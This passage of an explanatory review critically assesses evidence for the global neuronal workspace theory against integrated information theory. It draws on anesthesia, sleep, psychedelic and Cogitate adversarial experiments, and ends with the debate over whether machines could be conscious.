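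By contrast, electrical stimulation of the central thalamus reversed anesthesia in monkeys, and communication between cortical areas returned at the same time. Nearly all sedative drugs depress the thalamus, and its non-sensory parts help coordinate activity across the cortex, so depressing it may be one way anesthetics disable the workspace. Ketamine is again the exception, since it does not depress the thalamus.

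Evidence about specific contents comes more from sleep than from anesthesia. Strauss and colleagues (2015) played sounds to people as they fell asleep and recorded their brains' magnetic fields. In light sleep, roughly the first 200 milliseconds of the response weakened but mostly remained, while the late wave that normally follows a rare, unexpected sound disappeared. This is closer to the evidence needed to support the GNW, because it follows a particular stimulus through the brain. But it doesn't establish whether the late wave reflects hearing the sound or only what an awake listener does with it afterward.

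### The order in which people recover

The Michigan group's largest human test of these ideas, *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans* (Mashour, Palanca and colleagues, 2021), examined how the mind recovers after anesthesia. It included 60 healthy volunteers, with an average age of 27, at three American medical centers. A randomly chosen half received propofol and then three hours of deep anesthesia with isoflurane, while the other half stayed awake, reading or watching television.

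As the isoflurane wore off, the volunteers heard a recorded command every 30 seconds to squeeze one hand. The researchers counted consciousness as restored when a volunteer obeyed two sets of commands in a row. The volunteers then took six computer tests and repeated them every half hour for three hours. The awake group took the tests on the same schedule so the researchers could correct for improvement through practice.

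Executive function, the ability to plan, reason and switch between rules, returned early, although the researchers had predicted it would return last. Earlier imaging studies had suggested that the brain recovers from back to front, and executive function depends on the front. The volunteers' performance on Abstract Matching, in which people sort objects by rules they have to work out for themselves, was among the least impaired on waking and soon approached its earlier level. The researchers put the probability at 95% that accuracy on this test recovered more than half an hour before accuracy on the 2-back, a working memory test in which people respond when a pattern matches the one shown two steps earlier.

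Mashour and colleagues concluded that the prefrontal cortex becomes active early in recovery, as expected if the workspace had at least partly reassembled. There are several reasons to doubt that the data support this conclusion.

The claim that executive function recovers first is based only on Abstract Matching. The 2-back also depends on the prefrontal cortex, and it was among the slowest tests to recover. In its list of tests and brain regions, the paper links the 2-back to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and Abstract Matching only to the prefrontal cortex in general. Yet the discussion cites the early return of a test "associated with dorsolateral prefrontal cortex" as evidence for the workspace. The 2-back is arguably the better test of the GNW, because the theory holds that people use the workspace to keep an item actively in mind. If so, the slow recovery of working memory is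 a problem for the theory.

The order of recovery also depends on the measure. In the paper's simulations, speed on an object-memory test had a 98% chance of recovering more than half an hour before speed on Abstract Matching. Some of the estimates also conflict. One set places accuracy on a sustained-attention test among the first to recover, but in the simulations it mostly failed to recover.

The EEG results are clearer, but they provide little evidence about a workspace. The researchers measured how irregular the signals were at the front and back of the head, and how varied the patterns were across the scalp. Both measures fell under anesthesia and returned to baseline in the two minutes before the volunteers responded. Just after waking, irregularity was higher at the front than at the back. But varied signals don't show that brain areas are sharing information, and the researchers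 had decided against measuring connectivity between areas because a preliminary analysis suggested the available measures weren't robust enough. They also found no significant relation between the complexity of frontal activity and later performance on the executive test.

Finally, the GNW did not predict this order. The prediction came from the imaging studies, and it failed. If executive function had returned last, a supporter of the theory could have said that the workspace takes hours to reassemble fully. Mashour and colleagues explain the slow recovery on some tests in a similar way, attributing it to differences in timing across the workspace. The study barely tests the GNW, though it is good evidence that healthy young adults recover quickly and in stages from deep anesthesia.

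### Psychedelics, sleep and sedation

The center next compared states that diminish consciousness with states that may enrich it. In *Neural Correlates of Psychedelic, Sleep, and Sedated States Support Global Theories*, Dai, Jang and colleagues (2024) analyzed functional MRI scans of people who had taken LSD, nitrous oxide or a low dose of ketamine, people in the two lighter stages of non-REM sleep (N1 and N2), and people sedated with propofol.

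They set up two comparisons. In the first, global theories, in which they include both the GNW and IIT, predict that connectivity between large networks will rise under psychedelics and fall in sleep and sedation. Local theories predict the same changes in synchrony within small patches of sensory cortex. In the second, the GNW predicts changes in connectivity between the front and back of the brain, while IIT predicts changes mainly within the back.

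The results below use Cohen's d, the average change divided by a measure of how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| State | People | Front to back | Within the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 15 | No significant change | +0.62 |
| Ketamine, low dose | 12 | +0.87 | +0.76 |
| Nitrous oxide | 15 | +0.60* | +0.74 |
| Sleep, stage N2 | 29 | −0.53 | −0.71 |
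| Propofol, 1.9 μg/ml | 12 | −0.76 | −0.75 |
| Propofol, 2.4 μg/ml | 25 | −0.83 | −0.91 |
| Propofol, 2.7 μg/ml | 26 | −1.55 | −1.16 |

*Significant only before correction for multiple comparisons.

Connectivity between large networks followed the global prediction. It rose under all three psychedelics (d from 0.60 to 0.78) and fell in N2 sleep (−0.56) and under the three higher doses of propofol (−0.73 to −1.49). Local synchrony mostly moved opposite to the local prediction, falling under psychedelics, by as much as 1.86 for LSD, and rising in both stages of sleep. At the highest doses of propofol, however, it fell, as a local theory would predict. Dai and colleagues attribute this fall to doses that approach full anesthesia, which disrupts connections at every scale.

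The case against local theories is weaker than the title suggests. Synchrony between neighboring points in a resting brain is a poor measure of the feedback loops in recurrent processing theory, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that resting scans can neither confirm nor rule out such theories. They also note that more connectivity does not always mean more consciousness, since connectivity is excessive in seizures. The comparison also assumes that psychedelics and sleep belong at opposite ends of a scale.

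The second comparison favored neither side. Connectivity within the back of the brain and connectivity between front and back both fell in N2 sleep and deep sedation. The drop within the back was larger in sleep, and the drop between front and back was larger under the highest dose of propofol. Connectivity within the front alone did not change significantly in any state, but the GNW is about the front working with other regions.

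The study by Dai and colleagues was unlikely to count against either theory. Because neither theory specifies its regions precisely, they divided the brain at the central sulcus, the groove between the frontal and parietal lobes. That put several of the GNW's hubs, including the parietal ones, in the back half, so the GNW also predicts that connectivity there should fall with consciousness. A finer division into sensory and association areas did not help distinguish the theories. Links between frontal association areas and posterior sensory areas best matched the researchers' own ranking of the states, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but four other kinds of link all reached 0.94. When they used machine-learning measures to separate psychedelic states from sleep and sedation, a link within the back half ranked first. Dai and colleagues concluded that the two theories may be converging on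 shared mechanisms, but the results could equally mean that the measurements were too coarse to separate them.

By 2026 the title no longer named the theories, and most of the argument about them was gone. Dai, Jang and colleagues (2026) don't mention the GNW or IIT in the main text of *Opposing Network Patterns of Integration–Segregation in Psychedelic and Sedated States of Consciousness*, a February preprint with almost the same title as the August *Cell Reports* paper. They dropped the test of local synchrony and the division into front and back. Instead, they compared sensory and motor, attention, and association systems, and measured how varied the interactions between regions are over time.

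The February version also added seven people who had taken psilocybin, dropped the lightest dose of propofol and kept ketamine. Malcom's university announcement of the *Cell Reports* paper lists LSD, psilocybin and nitrous oxide but not ketamine, so it is unclear whether the final analysis included ketamine.

The central claim of the February 2026 analysis was that psychedelics and sedation have "mirror image" effects, with psychedelics increasing integration across the brain and sedation reducing it. Connectivity within networks, however, fell in both. The analysis also fits poorly with Mashour's 2014 argument that anesthetics mainly disrupt association areas and leave sensory areas relatively intact. Sleep and propofol caused the largest reductions in connectivity within the sensory and motor systems, within the attention systems, and between the two. The findings can both be true, since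 a sensory area may still respond to a flash after its resting connections have weakened. But the new result does not single out the frontal and parietal association areas on which the GNW depends.

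## The main objections and the replies

Because the Michigan scans are inconclusive, the case for the frontal cortex rests mostly on experiments in which people or monkeys detect a stimulus. Anyone who notices the stimulus also has to remember it, make a decision about it and respond, so critics argue that the late burst of frontal activity could come from those tasks rather than from seeing it.

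### Seeing a stimulus or reporting it

Much of this dispute is about the slow P3b wave. In 2011 Dehaene and Changeux called it the most consistent scalp sign of ignition, because it appeared in studies of both sight and hearing, and with many ways of hiding a stimulus. But an earlier wave, the visual awareness negativity, also tends to accompany seeing. It peaks about 260 milliseconds after the stimulus and may come from feedback loops among the lower visual areas. If this wave, rather than the P3b, is the mark of seeing, the evidence fits Lamme's theory better than the GNW.

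Michael Pitts and colleagues separated the two waves in 2012 and 2014. They showed people patterns that were irrelevant to their task but that they later reported seeing. These patterns produced the early negativity but no P3b. Cohen and colleagues, including Pitts, found much the same in 2020 with masked pictures of animals and objects. Visible pictures produced a strong P3b when people had to report what they saw, and none when they did not.

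Mashour and colleagues, who knew of Pitts's experiments but not Cohen's, reply that people may not have truly seen the irrelevant patterns, but could have seen them if they had paid attention. In that case, the early negativity reflects information that a person could access, and the P3b reflects access itself. Mashour and colleagues call the controversy unresolved.

That reply is possible, but if a missing P3b counts as a sign that people did not really see the stimulus, no experiment could show seeing without a P3b. A better defense is to stop relying on the P3b and look for ignition in some other way. The review cites one such experiment, in which Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2012) showed monkeys conflicting images that competed for awareness. The monkeys only watched, yet the firing of their prefrontal neurons matched the image they were presumably perceiving.

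Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for ignition in people who listened to sounds without any task. Starting about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a sound began, the same sound produced sustained brain activity on some trials and none on others. When the researchers interrupted at random moments to ask what people were hearing, this late activity predicted the answers. This is good evidence that all-or-none ignition does not depend on reporting. But the networks only partly matched those active during report, since the frontal components linked to executive control were missing. Some of the frontal activity in earlier experiments probably did come from the task.

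### The case for the back of the cortex

Proponents of IIT argue that experience doesn't need the prefrontal cortex. They point to patients who remained conscious after losing large parts of the frontal lobes. They also favor the posterior hot zone on theoretical grounds. Neurons there form dense, grid-like local connections, which should give high integrated information, while much of the prefrontal cortex looks more like a patchwork of separate columns.

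Dreams provide some of the critics' best evidence, because a sleeping person has no task and reports nothing until waking. Siclari and colleagues (2017) found that dreaming coincided with a drop in slow activity in the hot zone, in both REM and non-REM sleep. Mashour and colleagues respond that fast activity in the frontal and prefrontal cortex also accompanied dreams in REM sleep, which are richer and closer to waking life. This helps the GNW account for REM dreams but does little to account for non-REM dreams, which are poorer but still experiences.

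The review's reply to the objection from brain damage is more direct. Because the network is so widespread, losing one part should only make ignition harder. Consistent with this, Del Cul and colleagues (2009) found that patients with frontal damage needed a stimulus to be stronger before they saw it. The frontal cortex therefore seems to help stimuli reach awareness, but a raised threshold can't show whether anyone could see without a frontal cortex.

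### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate Consortium tested the two theories against each other in an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Dehaene, Tononi and Christof Koch, a prominent supporter of IIT, are co-authors, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

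Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. They all watched a series of clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked for two rare targets. In any block, half the pictures belonged to categories that could not contain a target. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of these irrelevant pictures too.

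The consortium registered three predictions for each theory:

| Question | Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content? | GNW | Prefrontal activity reveals a picture's category and orientation | Category yes; orientation only weakly, in MEG |
| | IIT | Posterior activity reveals both, and adding prefrontal activity does not help | Confirmed |
| How does it last? | GNW | The prefrontal cortex ignites when a picture appears and again when it disappears | Only when it appeared |
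| | IIT | Posterior activity lasts as long as the picture | Yes for category; orientation information faded |
| Which areas synchronize? | GNW | Areas selective for faces or objects synchronize briefly with the prefrontal cortex | Not on the registered measure; yes on an exploratory one |
| | IIT | Those areas stay synchronized with early visual cortex | No; synchrony was brief |

The first result is awkward for the GNW. A computer program using data from the implanted electrodes could tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy from prefrontal activity and more than 95% from posterior activity (chance is 50%). It could tell which way a face was pointing just as well from posterior activity, but not from prefrontal activity. With MEG data, prefrontal decoding of the direction was slightly better than chance, perhaps only because signals had leaked from posterior areas. Yet people plainly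 saw which way the faces were pointing. Dehaene still predicts, in his 2026 lecture slides *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, that workspace activity, including that of prefrontal neurons, contains "a complete neural code for any conscious contents".

Ferrante and colleagues think the most serious problem for the GNW is the lack of ignition when a picture disappears. When a blank screen replaces a face, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should update. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. The same analysis found that pattern at 10 electrodes in visual cortex, so the method could detect it.

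The prediction itself is also a problem, because it assumed that the brain holds the picture in a silent state between the two ignitions while the person goes on seeing it. The 2020 review treats items in silent storage as unconscious. Someone who looks at a face for a second and a half would then stop being conscious of it after about half a second, which is hard to believe when the face is in plain view. Dehaene's slides do say that conscious access need not last throughout a long stimulus, and a supporter could add that nobody in the experiment had any reason to notice when a picture vanished. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and the theory's own proponents had agreed to the prediction.

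The results also challenged IIT. Only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes tracked how long a picture stayed on screen. The lack of synchrony is more damaging, because IIT identifies consciousness with the way parts of a network affect each other. That test was weak, however, since only 12 electrodes were in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

### What the two camps made of it

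The GNW side's reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, treats much of the experiment as a success. Clearly visible pictures set off a brief ignition however long they were shown and whether or not they were relevant to the task, and sensory areas synchronized with prefrontal ones. The reply also objects that the experiment could not test the theory's central claim, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because it used only visible pictures.

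The first of these points has some merit, because frontal responses to irrelevant pictures are hard to explain by reporting. But the reply is too favorable to the theory in places. It puts ignition anywhere from 200 to 800 milliseconds after a picture appears, while the registered window was 300 to 500. It also quotes the *Nature* abstract on "sustained responses" but omits the words that place them in occipital and lateral temporal cortex, where IIT had predicted them.

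The objection about visible pictures applies to both sides of the argument. Without unseen pictures for comparison, the frontal response can't count as evidence for conscious access either, because unseen pictures might have produced it too. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they designed the study to test whether the proposed mechanisms are necessary for consciousness. They argue that if a mechanism is missing when people see a picture clearly, a weak stimulus can't explain its absence.

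IIT's proponents concluded that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary. They attributed the missing synchrony to the sparse electrodes and suggested that it may occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The conclusion about sufficiency goes well beyond the data, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex that responded to the pictures. The experiment did not test IIT's prediction that people would still see faces if that area were switched off.

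The next round of experiments will use monkeys and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, a longtime collaborator of Dehaene's, are among the coauthors. In animals, researchers can record single neurons, which Cogitate did not do. Other researchers can also now reanalyze part of the human data, since the consortium has released its MEG recordings, with EEG from the same sessions, in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*.

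More data may not settle the debate. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, argues that the main lesson of Cogitate is about measurement rather than the theories. Some higher-order theories also predict that the prefrontal cortex carries visual content, so even clear evidence for that prediction would not have distinguished the GNW from them.

### Could both theories be right?

Some researchers think the GNW and IIT are converging. Luppi and colleagues (2024) looked for a workspace in brain scans using a mathematical measure of synergy, the information that brain regions carry jointly but not separately. They found "gateway" regions that gather information, mostly in the default mode network, and "broadcaster" regions that distribute it, mostly in the executive control network. Integration within this workspace fell under anesthesia and after brain injury, and returned on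 recovery. Their account combines the GNW's architecture with IIT's emphasis on integration.

Storm and colleagues, also in 2024, compared several theories at scales from single cells to whole networks. Roelfsema, a co-author of the GNW review, worked on this paper with Marcello Massimini, who helped develop the perturbational complexity index. Dehaene's slides cite the paper under the heading of convergence, next to IIT and dendritic integration theory. The latter ties consciousness to long-distance feedback reaching the outer branches of layer V pyramidal cells.

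The theories may well be converging on which brain mechanisms matter, but they are not converging on what consciousness is. For the GNW it is a way of sharing information, and for IIT it is a physical system's power over itself, so two researchers could agree about every circuit in the brain and still disagree about its nature.

### Experience without access

Ned Block, the philosopher who introduced the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, thinks the GNW explains only access consciousness. One of his examples is a person deep in conversation who suddenly realizes that a drill has been pounding outside for some time. Block thinks the person was hearing the drill all along but only now has access to the experience.

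Block also uses an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed a grid of 12 letters too briefly for people to name more than about four. But if a tone just after the letters had gone indicated which row to report, people could name most of that row, whichever it was. Block infers that they experienced nearly all the letters, many more than the workspace can hold.

Lamme reaches a similar view from the physiology. He considers local feedback loops sufficient for experience, and these form before information spreads to frontal and parietal areas. In 2006, Dehaene and colleagues classed strong but unattended stimuli as "preconscious". Such stimuli activate sensory areas intensely, but people can't report them while attending to something else. Block and Lamme suggest that people do experience them.

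Supporters of the GNW answer that people in Sperling's experiment may see only fragments and the general look of most letters, and then mistake this for having seen them all. Dehaene also cites a 2012 review by Cohen and colleagues, which found no laboratory stimulus that people still see when another task fully occupies their attention. But those experiments depend on what people can report. If reporting takes attention, the experiments would give the same result whether attention is necessary for experience or only for reporting it.

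Mashour and colleagues' more basic reply is that Lamme's proposal "remains untested" because nobody has a method for producing experience without access. This is true, and a fair complaint about a scientific theory, but it does not favor the GNW. Nobody has a method for showing that experience is absent when access is absent either, and the GNW needs one to explain experience as well as access.

The late cue that can make people see a flash they would otherwise have missed illustrates the impasse. Mashour and colleagues think the cue creates the experience. Block could say that the experience was already there and the cue kept it from being forgotten. Both accounts predict the same answers from participants. Brain evidence could decide between them only if researchers first settled their disagreement about which brain activity counts as experience.

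### Would a machine with a workspace be conscious?

The 2020 review ends by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, who said he could not understand what he could not create. Mashour and colleagues write that consciousness science has not met that standard, and that they would like to see whether their ideas can become precise enough to build into a computing device. They cite a 2017 paper in *Science* by Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider on this point.

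The 2017 paper distinguishes three levels of processing. C0 is unconscious, specialized computation. C1 is conscious access, as in the GNW. C2 is self-monitoring, such as knowing that one has made a mistake or doesn't know something. Dehaene's lecture slides illustrate the difference between C0 and C1 with a car's low-fuel light. The car only turns on the light, while a driver who notices it can use the information for anything, such as changing route or asking a passenger for money. Dehaene and his co-authors judged that machines in 2017 mostly worked at C0.

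In his 2026 slides, Dehaene still calls consciousness a computational property that engineers could implement in machines. He also still describes current machines as collections of special-purpose programs that don't share information with each other. That description fit the software of 2017 better than it fits today's general-purpose language models.

Anil Seth, Block and Tononi took the opposite view in *Nature* in 2026. They concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is, and that researchers should treat this as the default. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, identifies their three main arguments: intelligence and consciousness are different, there are reasons to doubt that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and some theories tie consciousness to what a system is made of.

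Two of the three have made related arguments separately. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block proposes that consciousness may need the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations, as well as the computations themselves. On either view, a silicon copy of the workspace could share information perfectly without being conscious.

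Stephen Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, objects to the first argument. He says Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that anything a scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence. This settles the matter by definition, before any experiment. Research on people has made progress by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and has linked consciousness to functions such as global availability, metacognition and agency. Fleming thinks experiments should determine whether these functions need biology. He does agree that fluent language tempts people to see a mind in a chatbot that may not have one.

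Fleming is right that a definition can't settle the question, but an experiment on functions can't fully settle it either. It could show that a silicon system has global availability, but that would prove the system conscious only if availability is all there is to experience, which Block denies in the human case. Fleming says less about the other two arguments, though he doubts that reproducing the relevant biology in silicon is impossible.
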